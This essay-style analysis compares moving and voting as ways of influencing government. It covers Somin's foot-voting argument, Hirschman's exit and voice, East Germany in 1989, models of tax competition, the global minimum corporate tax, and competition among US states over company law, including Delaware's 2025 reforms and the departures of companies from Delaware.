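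This reply weakens his claim that movers choose knowingly. In *Free to Move*, an interview with JB (2020) about his book of that name, Somin compared government under ignorant voters to a doctor whose treatment patients can neither refuse nor judge. If the nurse takes a better-paid job in Texas, she benefits from any policies that helped create it, even if she doesn't know what they were. Unlike the patients, she can refuse the treatment by moving away again, but she may be no better able to judge it.

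Somin also answers Rhode and Strumpf, who found that American communities grew more alike as moving became cheaper. He argues that Tiebout's model predicts growing differences only if people's wants stay as varied as before, and that Americans may have come to want more similar things as immigrants assimilated and a national culture developed. This is possible, but if wants did converge, people have less to gain from sorting.

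A mover can also choose only among places that exist. If every town within reach of the nurse's hospital bans flats, she cannot get one by moving, and somebody has to persuade a council to change the rules. Somin grants that movers cannot decide how many jurisdictions there are or where their borders run. He adds that voters have little say over the basic structure of their government either, while movers can at least choose among different state constitutions and electoral systems.

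Moving almost certainly changes the government of one person, the mover. A vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of changing the government of 330 million people, an average of five or six people per vote. Somin's conclusion follows if political freedom means only control over the rules one lives under, but not if it also includes a share in deciding the rules for everyone.

Somin also claims that foot voting is fairly equal. American households with incomes under $5,000 a year were twice as likely as the average household to move between states, partly because poor people seldom own a house that ties them down. But many of them may have moved because they lost a job or a home, so their moving doesn't prove that they had good options. In an article for the Cato Institute, he adds that one person's ability to vote with his feet does not reduce anyone else's. That is true only while there is room,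 because in a town that allows no new houses, every family that moves in keeps another out. Somin wants to end zoning of this kind, which he blames for the recent fall in mobility.

### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

Somin compares moving and voting from the individual's perspective. Albert Hirschman, in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, considered how each affects a declining organisation. He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it. The railway could rely on public money, so losing customers did it little harm, and the customers who switched to lorries were the ones who would have complained most effectively.

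Exit helps an organisation recover when its managers notice the loss and still have the means to respond. Hirschman thought this required a mix of alert customers, who leave early and so warn the firm, and slower ones, who keep paying while it improves. If everybody leaves at once, a firm may go bankrupt before it can improve. If all the firms in a market are equally bad, dissatisfied customers just switch from one to another, and no firm loses enough of them to notice.

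Managers learn from voice both that something is wrong and what it is. The economist Milton Friedman argued that school vouchers, which let parents spend public money at a school of their choice, would allow them to express their views directly by withdrawing their children. Hirschman replied that stating a view is the direct way to express it.

Choosing where to live and voting can work against each other because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Suppose a public school gets worse, and a good private school nearby charges $10,000 a year. A family that would pay $15,000 to escape the decline leaves, while a family that would pay only $3,000 stays. The family that left would probably have campaigned harder to improve the public school. By contrast, a firm that raises its price tends to lose the customers who valued its product least.

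Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that makes people stay and argue when they could leave. It matters most when leaving is possible, because managers take complaints more seriously if they know the person complaining can leave. Cato Unbound's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* (2020) quotes him making this point and notes that he applied it to governments too. People lose this leverage once they leave.

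Somin questions how often people leaving a jurisdiction weakens efforts to reform it. In *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough* (Cato Unbound, 2020), he says this happens only if the people who leave could have forced through reforms that the others could not, prefer leaving even though they would probably have won, and have a way out that the others lack. He finds it hard to see why people who could win would leave.

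Parents have an obvious reason to move away from a bad school rather than campaign to improve it. A campaign might take five years to succeed, by which time a nine-year-old would be fourteen, and most of the benefit would go to other people's children. As with free riding, moving can be the better choice for each family even if all of them would gain by staying and campaigning together.

Somin has better evidence on other points. He cites peer-reviewed studies that found vouchers improved the public schools that pupils left, presumably because those schools did not want to lose more money. He also argues that people invest more in a place they chose, much as they may work harder at a marriage they chose than at one their parents arranged.

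Somin (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Nikole Hannah-Jones*, discusses a family that tried voice first. Hannah-Jones, a prominent journalist, sent her daughter to struggling, mostly black public schools in New York, hoping her family's wealth and political skill would help improve them. By Somin's account, the effort achieved very little, and the daughter eventually asked to move to a selective high school. The case supports his doubt that well-connected parents can force reform. But it concerns one family, and Hirschman worried about losing many such families who might have acted together.

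### East Germany in 1989

For most of its forty-year history, East Germany fitted Hirschman's original theory. Before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, more than two million people, including much of the potential opposition, left for West Germany. Later the government expelled some of its critics and released political prisoners to the West in return for payment.

In East Germany in 1989, exit (emigration) and voice (protest) grew together. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September, and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through it, while others crowded into the West German embassy in Prague. At demonstrations in Leipzig, some people chanted that they wanted to leave, and others answered, "We're staying here." The city's Monday demonstrations grew from about a thousand people in early September to some 70,000 on 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

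Hirschman (1993) returned to his theory to explain why flight and protest, which had mostly been alternatives before, had reinforced each other. People usually plan an escape in private, but when thousands escaped at once in front of television cameras, everyone could see how widespread the discontent was. The departures also alarmed people who meant to stay, including some who had been loyal to the state, and drove them to demand changes.

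The sociologist Steven Pfaff found in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) that emigration encouraged protest up to a point and weakened it beyond that. Departures signalled that the government was in trouble, but they also broke up the circles of friends and colleagues through which people organise. In a 2003 study, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim had compared East German counties and found that protest rose with emigration at first and then fell. The fall is better evidence than the rise that emigration affected protest. Discontent would have increased both emigration and protest even if neither affected the other, but that does not explain the fall.

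East Germany was also an extreme case. Its citizens could move to a larger, richer democracy where people spoke their language and the government treated them as its own citizens. Few governments face a threat of exit on that scale.

### Can a right to leave make a democracy more equal?

Many democrats object that moving, however decisive, is the wrong kind of choice. A customer can leave a shop but has no right to a say in how it is run. On this view, citizens are more like joint owners, and an owner who is told "leave if you don't like it" has lost his equal standing even if leaving is no burden. Allan, in *Reply to "How Foot Voting Enhances Political Freedom"*, notes that people normally call Somin's "ballot-box voting" simply voting, and would normally count "foot voting" as migration.

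Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, accepts the principle behind the objection, that people affected by a collective decision should have a part in making it, but argues that exit can serve this principle. Everyone can speak in a town meeting, but in a large city it takes education, organisation and free time to be heard, and people who lack these usually stay silent. A right to leave gives them some power without requiring much of them, and officials who might lose them have a reason to ask what they want. Warren does not expect the market alone to give everyone this power, since rich people are the ones who already have private schools to turn to. He wants the state to pay for everyone's alternatives, for example through vouchers, which would let people leave a bad school without moving house.

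*Taking Voice Seriously*, an article on how political scientists have used Hirschman's ideas, warns that a little choice may be worse than none. Suppose a school with 100 families will improve only if 60 leave or 60 join a campaign. If good alternatives are plentiful and 80 families leave, the school has to improve. If there are no alternatives, all 100 stay, and a campaign can recruit 60 of them. If there is room elsewhere for only 45, too few families leave to force the school to improve, and the 55 who stay are too few for a campaign to succeed. Most places have only a few schools or hospitals within reach, so *Taking Voice Seriously* expects that voucher schemes will often end up in this middle position. The argument is theoretical, and the article calls for experiments to test it.

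The political philosopher Kevin Vallier also treats exit as an addition to politics. *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason* (Vallier 2018) is written for liberals who think a law must be justifiable to everyone it binds, and who usually rely on public debate to achieve this. Vallier argues that letting people leave for another state in a federation can sometimes put more pressure on lawmakers than debate does.

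Somin's position is closer to this than his comparison of the two kinds of voting suggests. In *How Foot Voting Enhances Political Freedom*, he says that he does not want to abolish democracy and that electing leaders has value apart from its effect on political freedom. He also concedes that foot voting cannot protect land, and that central government will probably have to limit what states may do to land. People would have to secure those limits through politics.

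His best historical example also depends on voting. Southern states had stopped most black citizens from voting, and those who moved north gained the vote as well as better treatment. In 1928 black voters in Chicago, many of them migrants from the South, helped elect Oscar De Priest, the first black member of Congress from a northern state.

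## What happens when governments compete for firms and capital?

A family that moves to a town with lower taxes also gives up its old town's services, so Tiebout could treat its choice of town as a sign of what it wants. Even rich people who move mainly to save tax have to live with the services the lower tax pays for. But suppose a pension fund in Toronto sells its share of an Ohio factory and buys into one in Tennessee. Its members give up no public services, because they never used Ohio's schools, so the fund's choice shows only where it expects the higher after-tax return.

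Firms care about some public services, such as roads, ports and worker training, but have much less reason to care about libraries or homes for the elderly. In 1972 Oates argued that officials who want to attract investment will therefore hold spending below the efficient level, especially on programmes that do not directly help business.

### What a tax on capital costs a region

In 1986, George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski published a mathematical model of Oates's argument, and John Douglas Wilson published another. In his later survey, *Theories of Tax Competition*, Wilson treats Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model as the basic one because it is simpler.

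A country contains many small regions. People work in their own region and cannot move, but they can invest their savings anywhere, and the country's total stock of capital is fixed. Each region funds its public services entirely with a tax on the capital invested there. Its government wants only what is best for its residents.

Suppose one region has $100 million of capital and taxes it at 2 per cent a year. Investors can earn 5 per cent after tax elsewhere, so firms in the region have to earn 7 per cent before tax to attract them. If the government raises the tax to 2.02 per cent, firms give up projects that earn less than 7.02 per cent, and $200,000 of capital leaves. Competition leaves firms no spare profit from which to pay the tax, so wages fall by about $20,000, which is 0.02 per cent of $100 million. But the government collects only about $16,000 more, because the capital that left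 used to pay $4,000 in tax, so each extra dollar of public services costs residents $1.25 in lost wages.

The same steps work for any region. Let *t* be the tax rate, *K* the amount of capital and *e* the percentage change in capital when the tax rate rises by 1 per cent. In the example, *e* is −0.2. A small tax increase d*t* lowers wages by *K* d*t*. It raises *K* d*t* from the capital that stays and loses *t* |d*K*| on the capital that leaves. Since *e* is (*t*/*K*)(d*K*/d*t*), revenue rises by *K* d*t* (1 + *e*). Dividing the loss in wages by this gain shows that each dollar of revenue costs residents 1/(1 + *e*) dollars. A government that serves them stops adding services when the last dollar it spends is worth 1/(1 + *e*) dollars to them, whereas under Samuelson's rule it would continue until the last dollar is worth $1.

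| *e* | What the last dollar of services must be worth |
|---|---|
| 0 (capital never moves) | $1.00 |
| −0.1 | $1.11 |
| −0.2 | $1.25 |
| −0.5 | $2.00 |

### Why every region spends too little

The $200,000 that left is now taxed in other regions. If they also charge 2 per cent, they collect the $4,000 that the first region lost. For the country as a whole, the tax increase cost $20,000 and raised $20,000. The first region's government ignores this beneficial spillover to other regions because it answers only to its own residents.

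Suppose each region could open a clinic that costs $16,000 a year and is worth $18,000 to its residents. No region will do so alone, because raising $16,000 would cost its residents $20,000. If all the regions raised their tax to 2.016 per cent together, investors would gain nothing by moving their capital. The return to investors would fall slightly, and the residents, who are also the investors, would pay $16,000 for a clinic worth $18,000. This is a race to the bottom in the usual sense, in which each government makes the best choice for its own people given what the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had acted together.

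Regions gain less from acting together if the total amount of capital can shrink, because people may save less or invest abroad when returns fall. The result also depends on regions having no better tax. A head tax would not drive capital away, so raising a dollar would cost residents only a dollar, and Wilson notes that everyone in the model would prefer it.

The outcome depends mostly on whether the tax on capital exceeds the cost of serving it. Suppose a factory pays $20,000 a year in tax and the town spends $15,000 on its roads and fire protection. If the factory leaves, the town is only $5,000 worse off. If the factory had paid exactly $15,000, the town would be no worse off. According to Wilson, economists who extended Tiebout's model to firms from 1975 onwards assumed that taxes matched costs in this way, and found that competition for firms could then be efficient. The two theories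 conflict mainly because in one, firms pay for what they use, while in the other they pay for everyone's clinics and schools.

*Local Policy Choice* (Agrawal, Hoyt and Wilson, 2020) surveys other cases in which the basic result changes. If a region spends the tax revenue on something that makes firms more productive, such as a port, it may draw capital away from its neighbours, and its taxes may be too high. Capital cannot leave large jurisdictions so easily, so they lose less by raising taxes. Officials may also pay too much to win a big factory, because voters with little information see it as an achievement.

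Bidding for a factory may still send it to the town where it does the most good. If a plant is worth $30 million to one town and $20 million to another, the first can win by offering slightly more than $20 million, although most of the benefit then goes to the plant's owners.

### When competing towns choose the right standards

A government can also attract firms by relaxing its rules on pollution. In a 1988 article, Oates and Robert Schwab concluded that towns competing in this way would still choose efficient standards if each town were small, its pollution stayed inside its borders, its residents were all workers with the same preferences, and it did not tax capital beyond the cost of serving it.

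Suppose a town decides how much soot its factories may emit. A looser limit makes investment there more profitable, which attracts capital and raises wages. The town loosens the limit until the last tonne adds $1,000 to wages and does $1,000 of harm to residents. Because the residents both earn the wages and breathe the soot, they have a strong incentive to weigh the two correctly. Other towns may allow more soot, but the harm falls on their own residents.

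A town that relies on taxing capital has a reason to relax its environmental rules too far, even if it would otherwise choose them well. If allowing another tonne of soot attracts capital that brings the town $1,000 in wages and $300 in tax, the town will accept up to $1,300 of harm from the soot. The $300 is no gain to the country, because another town has lost it.

The result also fails when residents disagree. Pensioners breathe the soot without earning the wages, so a majority of workers will choose a pollution limit that is too loose once the pensioners' health is counted, while a majority of pensioners will choose one that is too strict. Oates and Schwab's conditions are about as demanding as Tiebout's, and few real towns meet them. Their result is most useful for showing that competition does not lower standards by itself.

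### A government that wants the revenue for itself

The arguments so far assume that every government serves its residents. In their 1980 book *The Power to Tax*, Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan instead assumed that government collects as much revenue as it can. They called it a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state. In their view, the threat that people and capital will leave protects taxpayers.

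A Leviathan raises its tax until the revenue lost on departing capital cancels the gain from the capital that stays, which happens when *e* reaches −1. Suppose a Leviathan governs the region with $100 million of capital and a 2 per cent tax. The table compares the cases where $10 million and $20 million of capital leave for each percentage point added to the tax.

| | $10 million leaves per point | $20 million leaves per point |
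|---|---|---|
| Tax rate that raises the most | 6% | 3.5% |
| Capital that remains | $60 million | $70 million |
| Revenue | $3.6 million | $2.45 million |

When capital moves more easily, the government takes $1.15 million less. Residents are better off if it would have spent that money on itself, but they may not be if it would have spent it on clinics.

This makes the theory hard to test, because the size of government doesn't show whether competition has removed waste or useful services. Since the 1970s, economists have checked whether countries with more local governments, or with more of their spending in local hands, have smaller public sectors. Many took a smaller public sector as evidence that competition was restraining Leviathan. But well-meaning governments also cut their budgets when they compete, as in the clinic example. Brülhart and Jametti (2019) point out in *Does tax competition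 tame the Leviathan?* that Oates admitted this in a footnote to his own 1985 study.

Brülhart and Jametti looked for a test that could tell the two apart, using local taxes in Switzerland from 1990 to 2009. Swiss municipalities share a tax base with their canton (the Swiss equivalent of a state). A municipality may set its tax too low to attract capital from its neighbours, or too high because it ignores the revenue its canton loses, as Berry's park district ignored the other local governments. In both cases, a smaller municipality ignores more of its effect on others.

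Among municipalities where citizens decided on taxes directly, smaller ones set higher rates, so taxes there were already too high and dividing the canton into more municipalities raised them further. This pattern disappeared where elected officials had more say. Brülhart and Jametti conclude that competition kept those officials from raising taxes.

Brülhart and Jametti's conclusion assumes, reasonably, that direct votes produce governments closer to what citizens want. The two groups of municipalities could also differ in other ways, although the study allowed for many of these. Even the municipalities where voters have less direct control hold referendums, so officials elsewhere may have more room to overtax, which would give competition more to restrain. The study supports Brennan and Buchanan's argument only where voters have weak control, and suggests that competition is a poor remedy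 where they have strong control.

### Sinn's selection principle

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn objected to comparing governments with firms. He argued in 1997 that governments have mostly taken on activities at which private markets failed, which he called the selection principle. Because competition among governments brings the market back, he expected it to fail in the same way.

Suppose a harbour costs $10 million a year to maintain, whatever the traffic, plus $1,000 for each ship. With 2,000 ships a year, each must pay $6,000 to cover the cost. Two private harbours competing for the same ships would keep undercutting each other, since any fee above $1,000 is better than losing a customer, and both would go bankrupt. Governments therefore build harbours. But if two governments compete for the same shipping companies, they have the same reason to cut the fee to $1,000.

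The comparison is imperfect because a government can make up the difference by taxing people who cannot leave. The harbour then stays open, and the low fee encourages ships to use it fully. But the people who pay the $10 million may get little of the benefit and may refuse to build the next harbour. Sinn's principle also assumes that governments chose their tasks well. Many have run airlines and steelworks that private firms could have run, and competition might usefully push them out of such businesses.

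### Four decades of corporate tax rates

The average corporate tax rate in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, was above 47 per cent in the early 1980s and had halved by 2021, according to *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026).

| Average corporate tax rate | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
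|---|---|---|---|
| OECD members | 24.7% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| G7 (seven large rich economies) | 31.5% | 27.0% | 29.1% |
| Tax havens | 13.5% | 13.3% | 14.6% |

The long fall in tax rates fits the model's prediction for a period in which capital became more mobile, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Many governments removed deductions while they cut rates, so companies' tax bills fell by less than the rates did. Governments may also copy each other's taxes because voters compare them with neighbouring governments, even if they don't fear that capital will leave. Agrawal and colleagues add that even clear proof that governments react to each other's taxes would not show whether the resulting taxes were too high or too low.

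Companies can also move their profits without moving workers or machines. A firm that makes and sells shoes in Germany can register its brand with a subsidiary in a tax haven. The subsidiary then charges the German business for using the name, which shifts profit to the haven. This lets governments compete for taxable profits alone, just as some compete to be the legal home of companies that do business elsewhere.

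### Standards that rose

Competition can also raise standards, and California is the best-known example. Federal law let the state set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and from 1977 it let other states adopt California's limits. Several did, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standard towards California's. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. People also call it a race to the top.

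The outcome depends on whether a rule applies to products sold in a state or to factories located there. A carmaker cannot escape California's exhaust limit by moving its factory, because the limit covers every car sold in the state, and that market is too large to abandon. Once the firm has paid to design a cleaner car, it gains if other states impose the same limit on rivals that have not yet designed one. But a firm can escape a limit on soot from the factory itself by moving to another state, and it can still sell its cars in California.

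Even for factories, the evidence of a race to the bottom is thin. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found in 2002 that American states tended to tighten their pollution rules when neighbours that were already strict did so, while changes in lax neighbours had little effect. Their study used firms' costs of complying with the rules between 1977 and 1994. David Wheeler, an economist at the World Bank, reported in 2001 that the air in major cities of China, Brazil and Mexico had become cleaner while foreign investment was rising. Both findings count against a general collapse in standards, but they cannot rule out that standards would have risen faster without competition, because people also want cleaner air as they grow richer.

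### The 15 per cent minimum tax

In October 2021, more than 135 countries and jurisdictions agreed to limit competition over corporate tax through a global minimum tax, often called Pillar Two. Under it, multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent wherever they operate.

Suppose such a group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent. It owes a top-up of €10 million. The haven has the first claim to this money if it has passed a domestic top-up tax. Otherwise the country where the group has its headquarters collects it, and if that country has not adopted the rules, other countries where the group operates can. The haven's low rate no longer saves the group anything, so the haven may as well collect the €10 million itself.

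The agreement lets groups exclude part of their profit from the top-up, in proportion to their payroll and physical assets in a country. If €30 million of the €100 million qualifies, the top-up falls to €7 million. A low rate can therefore still attract factories, though it does less to attract profits that groups book in a country without operating there.

By 2026, 33 jurisdictions had adopted all three ways of collecting the tax, 30 had adopted some and 155 had adopted none, according to Koch and colleagues. China and India had taken no substantial steps. Countries also respond to each other's decisions about the tax. A country was about 8 percentage points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax where 10 per cent more of its main investors had adopted the headquarters rule, presumably because another country would otherwise collect the money.

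The United States withdrew in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the tax to American companies. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* reports that the United States dropped the threat, and that 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026. Because the United States has its own minimum tax, groups with American headquarters are now exempt from the top-up taxes that other countries collect on their profits abroad. Mondaq's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* explains that they still owe any domestic top-up tax in the country where they earn the profit. A haven without a domestic top-up tax, such as the Cayman Islands, is therefore more useful to an American group than to a German one.

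The first results are encouraging for supporters of the tax. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (OECD 2026) compares groups just above and just below the €750 million threshold, before and after the rules took effect in 2024. It found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment among the groups that had to pay. It also estimated revenue, which Leigh Thomas of Reuters reports as between €79 billion and €109 billion in the first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's corporate tax receipts. But companies rarely close a factory within a year of a tax change, and the 2024 figures predate the American exemption.

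Some tax havens are earning more than before. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains, and Guernsey's treasury lead told the *Financial Times* that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving (Speck, 2026, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*). Ireland taxes large multinationals at 15 per cent and still taxes other companies at 12.5 per cent. It expects the higher rate to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, 2026, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*).

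Average corporate tax rates have stopped falling since the 2021 agreement, although Koch and colleagues caution that governments also needed money after the pandemic. Governments still compete through tax credits, partly because of how the rules count them. Suppose a group earns €100 million, pays €15 million in tax and receives a €5 million credit. If the credit counted as a tax cut, the group's rate would be 10 per cent, and a €5 million top-up would cancel the benefit. But the rules generally count the credit as income if the government will pay it in cash to companies that owe too little tax to use it. The group has then paid €15 million on €105 million, so its top-up is only €0.75 million and it keeps €4.25 million of the credit. Singapore has redesigned several of its credits to qualify. Bermuda introduced a 15 per cent tax for large multinationals in 2025 and passed a law the same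 year that gives credits to companies, mainly insurers, with staff and spending on the island.

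## What has competition over company law produced?

ExxonMobil was a New Jersey corporation from 1882 until July 2026, although its head office had been in Texas since 1989. An American company can incorporate in any state, even one where it does no business. That state's law then governs relations between the company's shareholders and its directors and managers, including when shareholders can sue a director and how easily managers can resist a takeover. Pollution and wage laws still depend on where the company operates.

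To become a Texas corporation, Exxon needed a board decision, a shareholder vote and some filings, but none of its employees had to move house. Tiebout's assumption that people can move freely is never quite true of families, but it is nearly true of companies choosing a legal home. Company law is therefore an unusually clear test of what governments do when leaving is easy.

States can also gain a lot from attracting companies. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. *Seeking Balance* (2025), by Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents shareholders, puts the state's income from corporate fees at about $2.2 billion a year. That is more than a third of its budget and roughly $2,000 per resident.

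Only the directors can propose a move. Shareholders then vote on it, and they rarely reject it. Archer Aviation, an aircraft maker based in California, failed in 2026 to move its incorporation from Delaware to Texas, although 234 million votes were in favour and 45 million against. According to LexBlog's *July Reincorporation Update* (2026), the move needed a majority of all the company's shares, and brokers held another 202 million that they could not vote on the question.

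### Do investors punish bad law?

In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accused Delaware of leading a race to the bottom. He argued that Delaware had relaxed the duties managers owed to shareholders because the state wanted revenue and managers chose where to incorporate. He proposed federal law as the remedy.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would punish managers who chose bad law. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each and moves to a state whose law lets managers take an extra $5 million a year for themselves. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that lowers the company's value by $100 million and its share price to $9. To raise $90 million for a new factory, it must now sell 10 million shares instead of 9 million. A rival could also buy the company at $9 a share, move it back and own shares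 worth $10. Managers who want to raise money cheaply and keep their jobs therefore have reason to choose law that investors like. Roberta Romano, the best-known later defender of this view, called state competition the "genius" of American corporate law.

The threat of a takeover depends on state law too. Suppose the rival offers $13 a share for the original company, a gain of $300 million for its shareholders. The chief executive owns 1 per cent of the shares, so she would gain $3 million but lose a job that pays $10 million a year. She has reason to prefer a state that lets her block the bid. In *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (2002), Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell argue that competition works badly on questions like this, where managers and shareholders want different things. They cite evidence that states with more anti-takeover laws attracted and kept more companies.

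Winter's argument is strongest for a young company that still has to sell shares, because bad law lowers the price its founders get for them. Investors who already own shares when the law gets worse cannot recover the loss by selling, just as the homeowners could not when their town raised its taxes.

### How many states are competing?

Cary and Winter both assumed that states competed vigorously. In 2002 Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar called this a myth. They argued that most states earn little from incorporations and that hardly any, apart from Delaware, made a serious effort to attract them. Delaware also has advantages that rivals cannot quickly copy. Its Court of Chancery specialises in company disputes and decides them without juries, and lawyers across the country know its past rulings.

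A state with so few rivals can charge high fees. Mark Roe argued in 2003 that Delaware faced a greater threat from the federal government, which can replace state company law at any time, than from other states. If he is right, Delaware's law before the recent departures reflected what the federal government would tolerate as much as what companies wanted, so it is weak evidence about competition among states.

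### The search for a Delaware premium

Economists have tried to settle the dispute by checking whether companies incorporated in Delaware are worth more than others. Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, compared companies by Tobin's Q, their market value divided by the cost of replacing their assets. He found that Delaware companies were worth significantly more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere and were more likely to receive takeover bids.

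The Delaware premium did not last. Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, used a refined method and found a premium only among small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 per cent of his sample by size, showed none in any year up to 2002. Francis and co-authors (2015), in *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?*, found signs of a negative effect. Anderson, Brown and Gupta (2017), in *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect*, initially found a premium, but it turned negative when they allowed for lasting differences that their other measures missed and added companies that trade in the United States but incorporate abroad.

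These results are unstable partly because companies do not choose their state at random. If ambitious companies favour Delaware because their investors' lawyers know its law, Delaware companies may be worth more for reasons unrelated to that law. Share prices around a move are hard to interpret for a similar reason. As Bebchuk and colleagues point out, a company may move just when it is doing well or expects a takeover bid.

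Rhee (2023), in *The Irrelevance of Delaware Corporate Law*, compared Fortune 500 companies from 2015 to 2019 on six measures of value and found no premium for incorporating in Delaware on any of them. He adds that if Delaware's law raised share prices, activist investors would campaign to move companies there, and they do not. He concludes that the states' laws are too alike for the differences to matter to investors.

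The lack of a premium is also consistent with the law mattering a great deal, if each company has already moved to the state that suits it best. Companies in Delaware and Nevada could then be worth the same on average, even though each would lose value if forced to switch to the other state. Nevada changed its law in 2001 to shield directors and officers from most liability, yet *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (Eldar, 2017) found no convincing evidence that incorporating there lowers share prices. For shareholders in a small company, the money saved on lawsuits may be worth more than the protection they lose.

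Comparing existing states also cannot settle Cary's complaint, because Delaware companies would show no discount if competition had made every state's law equally favorable to managers. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore ask what the law would look like without competition.

### Two rulings that angered controlling shareholders

In January 2024 the Court of Chancery cancelled a $56 billion pay award from Tesla to its chief executive, Elon Musk. The judge found that Musk had controlled the process and that the award was unfair to the other shareholders. That June, Tesla's shareholders approved the award again and voted to move the company to Texas. The judge refused to accept the second vote and awarded the lawyers who had brought the case $345 million.

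On 19 December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award and cut the lawyers' fee to about $54.5 million, but did not rule on whether the directors had breached their duties, according to SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *References & Further Reading* (2026). By then Tesla had been incorporated in Texas for more than a year.

The other dispute was about leaving Delaware. TripAdvisor's controlling shareholder, Greg Maffei, held about 43 per cent of the votes, and in 2023 the company proposed moving to Nevada, where he would face less risk of being sued. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) reports that the proposal passed only because of his votes, with minimal support from other shareholders. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that the move had to meet its strictest test of fairness, since it gave Maffei a benefit the others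 did not share. A year later the state's Supreme Court reversed that ruling too, holding that judges should normally defer to the board on such a decision.

After that ruling, a controlling shareholder can usually reincorporate a company in a state with weaker protection for the other shareholders, even if most of them object.

### The laws of 2025

Delaware's legislature responded to the threat of departures within weeks. In March 2025 it passed SB 21, which changed how judges review deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, such as the purchase of a business that shareholder owns. Previously, such a deal escaped strict review only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Now either approval is enough, unless the controlling shareholder is buying everyone else out. The law also limits shareholders' right to inspect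 company records, and a shareholder with less than a third of the votes cannot count as controlling. The state's Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in February 2026, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

In May 2025 Texas went further, letting public companies bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a set share of the stock, up to 3 per cent. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf for harming it, and any money recovered goes to the company. Sautter and Baheti (2026), in *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights*, calculate that 3 per cent of Tesla, which adopted the maximum, is worth about $42 billion. Among the one in five American families that own shares directly, the median holding is about $15,000.

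Another Texas law lets a company limit who can put a proposal to its annual meeting. Under such a rule, a proposer must have held $1 million or 3 per cent of the shares, whichever is less, for six months, and must seek the support of holders of 67 per cent of the votes. Directors can adopt the rule without asking shareholders.

Supporters say that small investors can pool their shares. Sautter and Baheti reply that small investors cannot easily find one another, because brokers hold most of their shares and they can identify fellow owners only through the company. The thresholds address a real problem, since a lawyer with a client who owns a few shares can start a case that costs every shareholder money. But they also block good cases. Few companies have set a threshold so far. By April 2026 the SMU initiative had confirmed one at only three of the 49 moving companies it tracked, though many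 of the 49 had chosen Nevada.

Nevada's own 2025 law lets companies keep internal disputes away from juries and spells out the duties of controlling shareholders.

### What share prices did

SB 21 is a better test of value than a comparison between states, because it changed the law for every Delaware company at once, including those that had never thought of moving. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, by Khoo and Tallarita, compares the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest incorporated elsewhere around 18 February 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public. The Delaware companies fell by 1.4 per cent relative to the others, or about $700 billion. Companies with unequal voting shares, which often give founders control, did 2.3 per cent worse than other Delaware companies.

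Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff (2025), in *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?*, found no difference in share performance between Delaware and other large companies in the S&P 500 index from the bill's introduction to its signing. Their five-week window included more unrelated news than a shorter one would, and they made few adjustments for differences between the companies. Khoo and Tallarita's result is more persuasive because the losses were larger where a controlling shareholder had more to gain. Even so, many founder-controlled companies are in technology, and their shares can fall together for reasons unrelated to the bill.

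Announcements of moves have had no clear effect on company value. The SMU initiative found an average change of −0.22 per cent on the day across 47 companies, which is indistinguishable from zero. With so few companies, however, the study could reliably detect only an average effect of about 1.1 per cent or more, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion.

### How many companies have left?

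The press calls these departures "DExit". *DExit* (Jetley and Mulford 2025) counts completed moves by public companies worth more than $250 million. The last row of the table uses the LexBlog list, which covers companies of all sizes and includes announced moves, including Archer's, which failed.

| | Moved to Delaware | Left Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 5 | 1 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | 5 | 16 |
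| January to early July 2026 (broader count) | 5 | 32 |

Dell moved to Texas in June 2026, and Energy Transfer and three other Texas energy businesses together announced moves covering $89 billion of equity. In November the trading firm Virtu, which was facing a shareholder suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery, said it would follow (Tian (2026), in *Delaware's federal court forced litigation funders into the open*). Exxon is not counted here because it left New Jersey, not Delaware.

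Of the 20 companies on the LexBlog list that chose Texas, 15 already had their head offices there, while none of the 14 that chose Nevada did. Texas mostly offers local companies a legal home near their operations, while Nevada offers inexpensive, protective law to companies based anywhere.

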